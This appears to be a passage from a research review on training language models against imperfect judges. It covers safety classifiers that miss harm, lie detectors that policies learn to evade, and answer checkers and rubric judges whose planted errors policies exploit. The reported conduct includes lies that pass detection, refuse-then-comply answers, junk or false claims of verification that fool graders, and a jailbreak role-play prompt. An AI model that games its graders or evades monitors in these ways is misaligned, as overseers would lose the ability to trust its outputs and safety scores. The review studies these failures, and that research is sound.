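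General caution may account for part of the improvement, because a policy that refuses more of everything will also produce less of the harm its judge misses. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, the untrained Qwen model refused 18%, and the Qwen policies trained on Jev's probability alone refused 48% and 77%. But caution isn't the whole explanation, since the run with the largest fall, from 1.02% to 0.03%, ended up refusing only 27% of those requests.

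The yes/no version of Jev's verdict raised the amount significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, which meets the criterion for escape. Total harm barely changed in the first run, from 17.1% to 16.5%, but fell from 19.5% to 12.4% in the second, where someone watching only the total would have seen a clear improvement.

Standard safety tests also miss the problem. HarmBench measures how often a model carries out harmful requests, and the untrained Llama model did so 28.7% of the time. Training with the yes/no reward lowered the rate to about 16.5% in both runs, and training on Jev's probability with the helpfulness score lowered it much further, to 1.7% and 3.3%. These rates are from the end of training and can vary a lot during it. One Llama policy trained on gpt-4o-mini's verdicts carried out 73% of the requests after 100 steps and 1.7% after 200.

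### Where the yes/no reward increased missed harm

Under Jev's yes/no verdict, missed harm rose more on medical and mental-health prompts (5.2 and 6.7 percentage points in the two runs) than on all other prompts (1.1 and 1.2 points, not statistically significant). This is the experiment's closest evidence of a blind spot in one harm category.

Health prompts were only about a tenth of the harmful prompts, so they account for just over a third of the total increase. The rest came from other topics, where the rise was too small to be significant. Lee and colleagues chose this split after seeing the results, and gpt-oss-120b's judgments showed no significant change on health prompts. These runs don't establish a health blind spot, but deliberately testing one would be worthwhile.

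### Why a yes/no verdict might do worse

A reward based on the judge's probability of harm can still be higher for a refusal than for a harmful answer that the judge misses, whereas a yes/no verdict scores them the same. In a hypothetical group of eight responses, Jev gives refusals a 0.01 probability of harm, subtly harmful answers 0.05 and obviously harmful answers 0.95, so it confidently passes the subtle ones. The table shows the advantages under each reward.

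| Group | Response | Probability reward | Yes/no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obvious harm | Refusal (6) | +0.58 | 0 |
| | Subtly harmful (2) | −1.73 | 0 |
| Some obvious harm | Refusal (4) | +0.61 | +0.58 |
| | Subtly harmful (2) | +0.51 | +0.58 |
| | Obviously harmful (2) | −1.73 | −1.73 |

When a group contains obviously harmful answers, both rewards teach the policy to avoid them, but they also reinforce subtly harmful answers because these score higher. In a group without obvious harm, the probability reward penalises subtle harm at full strength, while the yes/no verdict gives no signal. Such groups should become more common as training removes obvious harm.

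In the Llama runs, 92% of the harmful-prompt groups gave no signal when the reward was Jev's yes/no answer, compared with 70% to 75% when it was Jev's probability.

The rest is conjecture. It requires Jev to give missed harm a higher probability than the refusals in the same group, and the published results don't include that comparison. If the small differences are noise, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it, as *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows for closely clustered rewards. The conjecture also doesn't explain why missed harm would rise instead of staying level. The reward for answering harmless prompts may make the policy more likely to answer in general, with nothing in the blind spot to counteract this under a yes/no reward. Khursheed and colleagues saw a similar loss of safety when their reward favoured answers only to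 harmless and borderline prompts in mathematical form.

The threshold might also matter. The yes/no reward gave full marks to any response with a probability of harm below 0.5, including answers that Jev rated fairly likely to be harmful, so a stricter cutoff might have worked better. The choice of policy may also matter. Training on gpt-4o-mini's yes/no verdicts was followed by more missed harm in the Llama runs and slightly less in the Qwen runs, though none of these differences was significant. Lee and colleagues didn't train Qwen on Jev's yes/no verdict.

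Evidence from other tasks is limited. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a pilot in which models learned maths and programming from another model's judgement. Training on the judge's probability raised accuracy by 9.0 points on average, compared with 7.3 points for training on its yes/no verdict. But the verdict did better on programming, and there was only one run of each kind.

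A judge that gives a few grades may be a useful middle ground between a pass/fail verdict and a continuous score. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) shows that a pass/fail verdict hides any change in a judge's underlying score that doesn't cross the cutoff, and recommends at least three grades. The work is theoretical, with some tests on maths and science answers. Lee and colleagues tested only pass/fail verdicts and continuous scores, so nobody knows whether three grades would be enough here. Even a continuous score can't help with a harmful answer that the judge scores exactly like a safe one.

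### Refusing first and answering afterwards

The two reference judges gave different results for the Llama policies trained on WildGuard's probability. Missed harm barely changed when measured with Qwen3Guard. When measured with gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, a significant increase, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other.

Most of the responses behind this rise open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such late responses unsafe. If gpt-oss-120b's labels are correct, the policy learned a style of answer that both WildGuard and the primary reference judge miss.

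Overall harm still fell in these runs. In the run with the significant rise, the figures from gpt-oss-120b imply that the share of responses to harmful prompts that were harmful fell from about 10% early on to about 3% late in the run. But the proportion of those harmful responses in WildGuard's blind spot rose from a tenth to about two thirds. The trained policies carried out fewer HarmBench requests than the untrained model, but their average harm scores on StrongREJECT were higher, at 0.046 and 0.031 compared with 0.018. Nobody checked the responses by hand.

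*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also describes using Qwen3Guard as a training reward and measuring the resulting policies with other judges, including WildGuard, so that a policy couldn't look safe just by satisfying its own judge. The WildGuard runs show a limit of this precaution, because Qwen3Guard passed most of the suspicious answers even though it played no part in the reward.

A lack of training examples may explain why safety classifiers miss harmful responses that open with a refusal. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, built a classifier that checks a response as a model writes it. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in their initial training data, only 2.2% contained any safe text before the harm began, which they describe as typical of such collections. A classifier trained on these examples could learn to treat an opening refusal as a sign that the whole response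 is safe. WildGuard's training data may differ, so this is only a possible cause.

A case study in *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes answers with the same structure. The researchers deliberately corrupted the safety labels used to train reward models, making some examples more likely to be corrupted than others. They trained one reward model directly on the corrupted labels and others with methods for correcting label errors, including their own, CleanRM. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B against these reward models with GRPO.

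The case study uses two jailbreak prompts, one for each policy, that ask the model to play a character with no morals and then request help involving illegal drugs. The policy trained with CleanRM refused both times. The policies trained with the uncorrected reward model and with four other correction methods complied. The prompt for Llama asked for two replies, one in the model's usual voice and one in character. These policies refused in the first reply and gave the harmful answer in the second.

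Pan and colleagues conclude that the faulty reward models still score jailbroken answers too highly and that GRPO passes this error on to the policy. That is plausible, but they don't report the reward models' scores for these answers or how the policies responded before training. The policies might have complied with these prompts from the start, in which case the faulty reward models merely failed to fix the problem. Even if the error did transfer, two selected examples can't show how often this happens.

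In the broader results, better reward models led to safer policies. On HarmBench requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, an automatic judge rated 66.5% of the Qwen policy's responses safe after training with the uncorrected reward model and 79.4% after training with CleanRM. For Llama, the figures were 52.2% and 69.6%. But the label errors weren't confined to jailbreaks, so these numbers measure the effect of a generally better reward model rather than the effect of fixing one blind spot.

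### What human readers found

Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard, the reference judge, had labelled "unsafe" or "controversial". The final human label was "harmful" for only eight of these 60 (13.3%). The amounts of missed harm were calculated from the "unsafe" label, and only two of the 18 responses with that label were harmful according to the final human label (11.1%). Qwen3Guard had therefore overstated the missed harm by a factor of seven to nine.

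Late in these two runs, the measured amount was just over 1% of responses to harmful prompts, which the correction reduces to about 0.1%. Qwen3Guard can also miss harmful responses. Among responses that both it and Jev called safe, the annotators found about 0.1% harmful after weighting. Because that group contains most of the policy's output, it may hold about as much real missed harm as the group that Qwen3Guard flagged. Both estimates are based on a handful of responses.

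The human labels are uncertain. The two annotators agreed little (kappa = 0.21), and they never both labeled a response harmful when the judge had confidently passed it. If a response counts as harmful when either annotator labels it so, the 13.3% rises to 33.3%.

In total, Jev confidently passed ten responses that the final labels marked as harmful. gpt-4o-mini, the judge that would have handled Jev's uncertain cases, caught none of the ten. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. The annotators disagreed about all ten, so some of these misses may reflect reasonable differences over where harm begins rather than a blind spot shared with Jev.

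In cases where Jev was unsure, gpt-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful responses but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. Sending those cases to gpt-4o-mini can therefore make a policy more cautious without addressing the harmful responses that Jev confidently passes.

The audit sampled only the end of training, so it can't confirm that missed harm fell. If Qwen3Guard overestimates missed harm by the same factor throughout, then missed harm did fall, but its measured level is too high. The audit also left out the runs with yes/no rewards. Some of the answers that appear to escape the judge in those runs could be ones that people would consider harmless, such as blunt medical advice, so the evidence that yes/no rewards are worse has a serious gap.

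### No run without the blind spot

The experiment has no control run in which Jev's blind spot was repaired. Lee and colleagues compare early and late training within each run, which shows whether missed harm rose or fell, but not how much lower it would have been with a judge that caught it. In the Llama run where missed harm fell from 1.74% to 1.30%, a repaired judge might have brought it down to 0.3%, which would mean the blind spot mattered a great deal, or only to 1.2%, which would mean it hardly mattered.

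The runs differ even in their early figures, which are averages over 50 steps of training. A faster-learning policy has already improved during those steps. Under Jev's probability alone, 10% to 14% of the Llama policies' early responses to harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 17% to 20% under its yes/no verdict.

None of the alternative rewards removes the blind spot. Sending uncertain cases to gpt-4o-mini doesn't change the verdict on responses that Jev confidently passes. Using gpt-4o-mini for every harmful prompt doesn't help much either, because it agreed with Jev on 97% to 98% of the responses Jev was confident about.

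Jev's blind spot is also hard to test on new requests, because it consists of harmful responses that Jev rates as unlikely to be harmful, not a known topic or style. The same request can produce one harmful answer that Jev catches and another that it misses. If missed harm falls, the policy might be refusing more of these requests, or its harmful answers might have become easier for Jev to catch. An experimenter who made the judge blind to a topic such as fraud could tell these explanations apart by counting all harmful answers to fraud requests, whatever score the judge gave them.

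## Varying how many lies a detector misses

Lee and colleagues didn't vary the size of the judge's blind spot, so their experiment can't show how the outcome depends on it. Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied the size in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, which studies lying rather than harm. They trained chat models on preference data labelled with the help of a lie detector, and repeated the training with the detector set to catch more or fewer lies.

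The DolusChat dataset has 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, the assistant runs an app that has recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

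Cundy and Gleave simulated the labels of a developer who uses two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie if they don't notice it. Expensive labellers, who see the responses the detector flags, recognise lies and prefer the truth. The simulation gives a fixed value of 2 to a lie the detector misses, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie the detector catches. A truthful answer flagged by mistake still gets 1, so false alarms don't distort the labels.

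One response in each pair is then labelled as preferred, with odds that depend on the difference in value. A missed lie beats the truth 73% of the time. A caught lie beats it 12% of the time, as Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues state in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a follow-up study. (The original paper gives 5%, but its formula yields 12%.)

The detector is a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the model processes a response. Moving the detector's threshold changes the detection rate $t$, the share of lies in the data that the detector catches. The detector is not used after labelling.

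Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, then trained it further with either GRPO or DPO. With GRPO, a reward model fitted to the labels scored new responses from the policy. With DPO, the policy learned only from the fixed labelled pairs. GPT-4o judged whether the trained policies lied on new prompts, and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

### What a lie earns and how often policies lied

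Under GRPO, the policies lied in response to most prompts once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and the lying rate climbed above 85%. The change was abrupt, but the exact threshold is uncertain because the paper gives it as 60%, 70% and 75% in different passages. With DPO, the lying rate increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

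The GRPO threshold is surprisingly high. If the detector's misses were random, a lie would earn 2 with probability $1-t$ and −1 with probability $t$, for an average of

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

The truth always earns a reward of 1, so lying would earn more on average only if $t$ were below 1/3. Even at its least sensitive reported setting, the detector caught about 35% of lies, so if its misses were random, honesty should have earned more in nearly every run.

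The table applies this sum to three policies that Cundy and Gleave examined closely. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the reward values and the labelling formula.

| Method | Lies caught in the data | Average value of a lie | Pairs in which the label favours the lie | Trained policy's responses that lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |
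| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |

The first policy lied almost all the time, although a typical lie in its data was worth much less than the truth and the labels favoured the truth in most pairs.

Two details of the training could raise the break-even point, but neither could raise it to even the lowest estimate of the observed threshold. First, the labels record only which response won, and they favour lies overall when $t$ is below 38%, slightly above one third. Second, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which could raise the break-even point to 50% if the detector missed every lie on some prompts and caught every lie on the others.

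### Misses that a policy can learn

The most likely explanation is that the misses weren't random. Cundy and Gleave found that the detector relies on wording as well as on whether a response is true. They also found that the trained policies' lies almost always passed the detector used in labelling. A lie that always passes is worth 2 no matter what share of the dataset's lies the detector catches.

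GRPO can reinforce lies that the detector misses even when lying earns less on average than answering truthfully. Suppose the reward model reproduces the values exactly, and the policy writes four truthful answers, one lie that the detector would miss and three that it would catch. The lies earn −0.25 on average, but the missed lie has an advantage of +1.46, compared with +0.56 for each truthful answer and −1.24 for each caught lie. The update therefore discourages the three caught lies but reinforces the missed lie more than any truthful answer. If missed lies have something in common, the policy can learn to produce more of them.

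*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared random misses with real ones. The researchers trained a small model on programming tasks where it could cheat by overwriting the tests, and penalised it whenever a monitor flagged cheating. Some monitors were real classifiers or language-model judges, and others used the correct labels with a share of them flipped at random. The random monitors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, prevented cheating as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. The results with random monitors also followed the expected rewards. With a 90% accurate random monitor, cheating earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

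Break-even calculations also worked well in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026). In its main task, a model decides whether a statement follows from a set of rules. The model earns a fixed reward whenever it claims that the statement follows, even if it is bluffing. If it honestly answers that the statement doesn't follow, it earns a larger reward, but only if a checker accepts its supporting work. No run ended in bluffing when honesty had the higher expected reward at the start.

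For cases where bluffing initially had the higher expected reward, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's initial success rate. All nine lottery runs ended in bluffing, while five of the nine matching checker runs stayed honest because the model's supporting work improved enough to make honesty more rewarding. The initial expected reward therefore doesn't reliably predict the outcome when training can change the odds. In the lie-detector experiment, training instead increased the chance that a lie would pass.

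### What the reward model adds

The policy received scores from a reward model that had to infer the values 2, 1 and −1 from noisy labels, so the reward model could have distorted the incentive.

This distortion probably made the policies more honest. If a policy could always find a missed lie and the reward model scored it correctly, lying would be rewarded at any detection rate below 100%. But the policies became honest at 90%. A detector that catches 90% of lies leaves few missed ones in the data, which makes it hard for a reward model to learn how they differ from the caught ones.

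Cundy and Gleave tested this with a second reward model, trained on the values themselves instead of on which response won. This model should more easily identify lies the detector missed. With it, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies for the policies to become honest, compared with about 60% with the first reward model.

But Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy fully explains the sharp increase in lying. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that this second reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, while the policies' rate of lying jumped from about 25% to 90%. Reinforcement could explain the rest of the increase, since each successful kind of lie becomes more common in later groups and so receives more reward.

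### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between GRPO and DPO to exploration. A GRPO policy can learn by trial which lies the detector misses, whereas a DPO policy is trained on one fixed lie per prompt, so it mainly learns how often the labels favour lies. The table fits this account because the DPO policy's rate of lying (15%) is close to the share of pairs that favoured the lie (23%).

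DPO also doesn't use a separate reward model, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. Running DPO on fresh responses from the policy, ranked by the same reward model, would separate the two effects.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, also got a mild result with DPO. They ranked the starting model's responses with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Training on the resulting pairs lowered the share of toxic responses from 23% to 14–15%, and the probe remained accurate afterwards. They ran each condition once, on a one-billion-parameter model, and their labels did not favour toxicity that the probe missed.

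DPO may offer less protection when a blind spot is visible in the request. It did slightly worse than reinforcement learning in Dutta and colleagues' experiment with angry outbursts, where the fixed pairs already showed which requests were exempt, so the policy did not have to discover them. A judge that misses all insurance fraud has this kind of blind spot, while one that misses only subtly worded fraud advice is more like the lie detector.

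### The pull of the starting model

When the detector caught about 68% of lies, GRPO policies trained with a KL penalty weight below 0.05 told undetected lies about 90% of the time, and lying fell towards zero as the weight increased. The weight mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies, and it made no significant difference under DPO.

The penalty helped because it pulled the policy towards a fairly honest model. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two predictors of undetected lying after training: the starting model's rate of undetected lies, and how much higher the reward model scored lies the detector missed than the truth. Higher values of both were associated with more lying, and in 12 of 14 sets of runs the two effects did not differ significantly in size. These are correlations across runs that also differed in other ways, such as model size.

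Cundy and Gleave saw no clear effect of size among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models with up to 405 billion parameters, adjusting the penalty so that every model drifted about equally far from its starting point. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models preferred missed lies more strongly, but larger starting models lied less, and the second effect seems to have outweighed the first. Even so, in one variant with a detection rate of 60%, a 70-billion-parameter policy lied in response to 78% of prompts.

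### From missed lies to missed harm

The main lesson for harm experiments is that the size of a blind spot doesn't determine whether a policy will exploit it. At the same 68% detection rate, training produced mostly honest or mostly dishonest policies depending on the KL weight. A harm experiment that tests one blind spot at one KL weight could therefore produce a policy that exploits it or one that doesn't.

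The values assigned to lies matter too. Suppose a missed harmful answer earns $m$ more than a refusal, and a caught one earns $c$ less. If the misses are random, answering pays when

$$t < \frac{m}{m+c}$$

In the lie-detector experiment, $m=1$ and $c=2$, which gives one third. In the earlier fraud example with leftover helpfulness, $m=0.2$ and $c=0.8$, which gives 20%. For a silent hole, $m=0$, so harmful answers never get a higher reward than refusals, even if the policy can predict exactly what the judge misses.

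The labels in the lie-detector experiment favoured undetected lies, so its threshold of about 70% can't be applied to a judge that only fails to notice harm. Lee and colleagues' main runs had no such bonus for undetected harm, which may be one reason why the amount of harm their judge confidently passed fell. The lie-detector experiment is more comparable to a blind spot where harmful responses still earn reward for being helpful.

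### Later training against probes

In later experiments, probes supplied the training signal directly, sometimes with good results. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correcting or retracting its own doubtful claims. Probes on a frozen copy of the model supplied much of the score. The trained policy made 10% fewer false claims on its own, and 58% fewer when probes also flagged claims for it to correct as it wrote. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained policy's activations as on the frozen copy's. Nothing else in the reward favoured false claims, so this was an easier test than one in which undetected lies earn a bonus.

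In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained two chat models that readily answered harmful requests to lower a probe's harm score. With a fixed probe, the training objective reached its optimum, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially. However, the models rarely learned to refuse, and many of their answers became disrupted text.

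The method worked better for honesty. A reasoning model's score on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its answers stayed coherent. New probes fitted after training still detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before.

These results add a factor that Cundy and Gleave held constant, which is whether the detector is updated as the policy changes. They don't change the threshold near 70%, because the researchers neither varied the share of misses nor gave extra reward for missed harm. The failure of the fixed probes may not apply to the lie detector, because those probes read the activations of the model in training, whereas the lie detector read only the original model's. The nearest equivalent for the lie-detector experiment would be to label fresh responses partway through training and refit both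 the detector and the reward model.

The need for updating suggests that a miss rate measured before training can understate the blind spot later in training. Wong and colleagues likewise found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training.

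## Planted errors in answer checkers and rubric judges

The lie detector's misses were hard to study because nobody had chosen them. Other researchers deliberately plant an error in a judge, on tasks where they know the right answer. They then know exactly what the judge gets wrong and can see whether the policy learns to exploit the error.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small models for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, and no sum appeared twice. A correct checker gives a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. Each planted error changes some of those verdicts by a simple rule. The table shows the percentage of new sums that the trained models got right.

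| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
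| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed learning. So did the systematic false rejections in the fourth row, because the models stopped using the marker and then learned normally. When the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps, so "delay" somewhat understates the effect in some of these runs. Random errors can also do more harm than theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

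The systematic false accepts did far more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The models wrote four answers to each sum, and by then all four usually earned the same reward, so training stalled.

A stalled model may still be able to do the task. The Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" error got at least one of 16 attempts right on 90.0% of the sums, compared with 91.0% for the model trained with the correct checker, so it had mainly failed to become reliable. With the "python" error, the figure fell from 86.2% before training to 4.0% after.

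The number of errors didn't predict how much the checker harmed training. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepts near misses so that it accepted them only on one side of the true answer. This checker makes strictly fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors keep pushing the policy to overestimate or underestimate, while errors on both sides cancel out.

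### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

Rewarding a word could also change the rest of the answer. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but those rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and, having no way to run it, made up its output. For the sum above, the "python" model gave −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They sample answers from the starting model, compute each answer's advantage $A^*$ with the correct checker, and average it over the set $S_t$ of answers that contain the pattern $t$:

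$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A positive value means that answers with the pattern tend to be better than answers without it. About 60 different errors were then planted, each rewarding one short phrase that appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's answers. Four of these errors show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Starting answers that contain it | Conditional advantage | Right answers after training |
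|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but one did no visible harm, while the other left the model repeating its instructions instead of answering. The harmless phrase was half as common as the harmful one at the start. The model used it less as it got better at sums, and the error stopped mattering. The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common as correct work did, so the checker soon accepted nearly everything and learning stalled.

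Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as conditional advantage times initial frequency. The formula is a useful reminder of what matters, but it would mislead if taken literally, because the product is negative for "let me verify", which did best of the four, and positive for two phrases that lowered the model's score by about 20 points. Egashira and colleagues treat the two as separate factors. Frequency largely determines whether the policy picks up a pattern, and conditional advantage largely determines what happens if it does.

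Even a gross checker error can be harmless if the starting model never triggers it. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the word, so training went about as well as with the correct checker.

The checker also has to reward an error reliably for models to exploit it. When it accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models didn't exploit the error. At 80%, learning was much slower, and the Qwen model began to collapse before recovering. This makes sense if the policy learns the task quickly enough, because a model that gets 90% of its sums right averages a reward of 0.9 per answer, which is far more than the 0.5 it would average by answering "python" in the first case but only slightly more than the 0.8 in the second.

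Using the correct checker on one step in ten also helped, so that learning was delayed instead of plateauing, but preventing the "python" collapse took a correct checker on every second step. In most cases the policies kept using the rewarded word and learned to combine it with correct work, so a policy can keep triggering a judge's error after the error has stopped hurting its performance.

### How long a rare output stays harmless

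Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that wrong rewards for rare outputs have little effect, at least for a while. They compare two copies of a policy. One trains on the true reward and the other on a reward that is wrong only for some set of outputs. Up to time $T$, the probabilities that the two copies give to any group of outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$, provided that the starting policy produces the wrongly scored outputs with a probability of no more than

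$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest error in the reward, and $B$ is the length of the longest vector the model uses to represent an output. The proof works because an output's effect on each update is proportional to its own probability. The probability of an unlikely output therefore grows slowly, even if its reward is far too high.

The allowed probability shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an output rare enough to ignore in a short run may not be in a long one. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple kind of policy. It also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which favours rare rewarded answers.

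Some errors help training. Shang and colleagues show that when a policy often produces mediocre outputs and seldom produces the best one, rewarding the mediocre outputs accurately can keep the policy producing them for an arbitrarily long time. A judge that underrates those outputs can therefore speed up learning. In safety training, if a policy almost always refuses bluntly and the judge scores blunt refusals too low, the policy might learn sooner to refuse and offer safe help, as long as harmful answers score even lower.

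### Predicting which flaw a policy exploits first

If frequency matters this much, it should be possible to predict before training which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit. Lyu and colleagues tested this with judges that compare answers to maths problems with a reference answer. Some of these judges accept junk, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:", or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The exposure of a junk pattern is the number of rewarded examples to expect in each training step:

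$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{(rate at which the policy writes it)} \times \text{(rate at which the judge accepts it)}$$

Each step used 256 responses. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, rarely wrote junk on its own, and only 19 of 174,760 responses fit any of the 14 patterns studied. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained the policy to write junk and left the judges' natural flaws unchanged. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with junk. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting models so that how often the policy wrote a pattern didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

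A pattern counted as exploited when its share of wrongly accepted test answers rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next test. This happened in 12 of the main runs. Exposure identified the first pattern exploited in all 12, the acceptance rate alone in six and frequency alone in two. In five of these runs, that pattern had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest frequency.

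One of the later runs shows how the prediction works. The policy wrote a false claim of authority, roughly that its advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, in 2.13% of its responses, and the judge accepted 61% of those. In 0.59% of its responses it claimed that theorems proved the answer correct, without working anything out, and the judge accepted 90%. The exposures are

$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3 \qquad\qquad 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$$

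The second pattern fooled the judge more easily, but the policy exploited the first. In the main runs, exploitation had begun at roughly step 280 divided by the exposure. That predicts a start at about step 82 here, with a window from 44 to 153, and exploitation actually began at step 60.

Lyu and colleagues recorded this prediction and nine others before training. Six of the ten runs used starting models with only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one and either the acceptance rate or the frequency predicted the other. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six, and all six onsets fell inside the predicted window. In the other four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule. Exposure predicted the right pattern in three of these, while the acceptance rate alone did so in none.

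The prediction failed even though the judge accepted the predicted junk pattern 30% of the time. The judge also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary responses, so the junk received barely more reward than an average answer. An exploitable error in the judge isn't enough for the policy to learn to exploit it if honest answers are rewarded about as well.

That also explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. It appeared in 12 of the 21 runs with planted junk and hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and in none of the 12 runs on problems that the model usually solved. The judges accepted junk equally often in both settings. But early in training they accepted 61% to 67% of all responses on easy problems, compared with 19% to 23% on hard ones. Accepted junk therefore had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

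Exposure predicts only the first flaw that a policy exploits. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the run above with a different random seed, the false claim of authority rose sharply at step 50, but the claim about theorems followed at step 70 and had replaced it by the end. Once most responses in a group use the same trick, only a trick that the judge accepts more often can beat the group's average. A policy might likewise exploit a safety judge's most complete blind spot only after exploiting a smaller one.

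These results come from one small policy, and the 12 main runs share three starting models. Without the planted habit, the policy did not exploit any flaws in 300 steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which flaw comes first than of how often exploitation happens in ordinary training.

Ordinary training can go wrong in the same way, though. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with an unaltered judge in which 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". They also describe programming tests that accepted some wrong programs, which raised the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. The wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common over 800 steps, apparently because the policy could learn nothing from those errors. Across 58 studies, they conclude that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce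 the error. The evidence is fairly narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### A bonus for praise, blessings and favourite words

Judges that grade open-ended answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, have no answer key to be compared with. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a bias of their own. In their system, called CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric and a second looks for a particular habit. The reward is

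$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer shows the habit and 0 otherwise. The first score tracks quality throughout training, and the gap between the two scores shows how much of the bonus the policy is collecting.

They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, answering health questions and following detailed instructions, and rewarded one of four habits in each run: using certain words, adding blessings or kind wishes, praising its own answer, or keeping to a fixed format. The policy exploited the reward in six of the eight combinations of task and habit. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of the habit in good answers with its odds in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began.

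| Task | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

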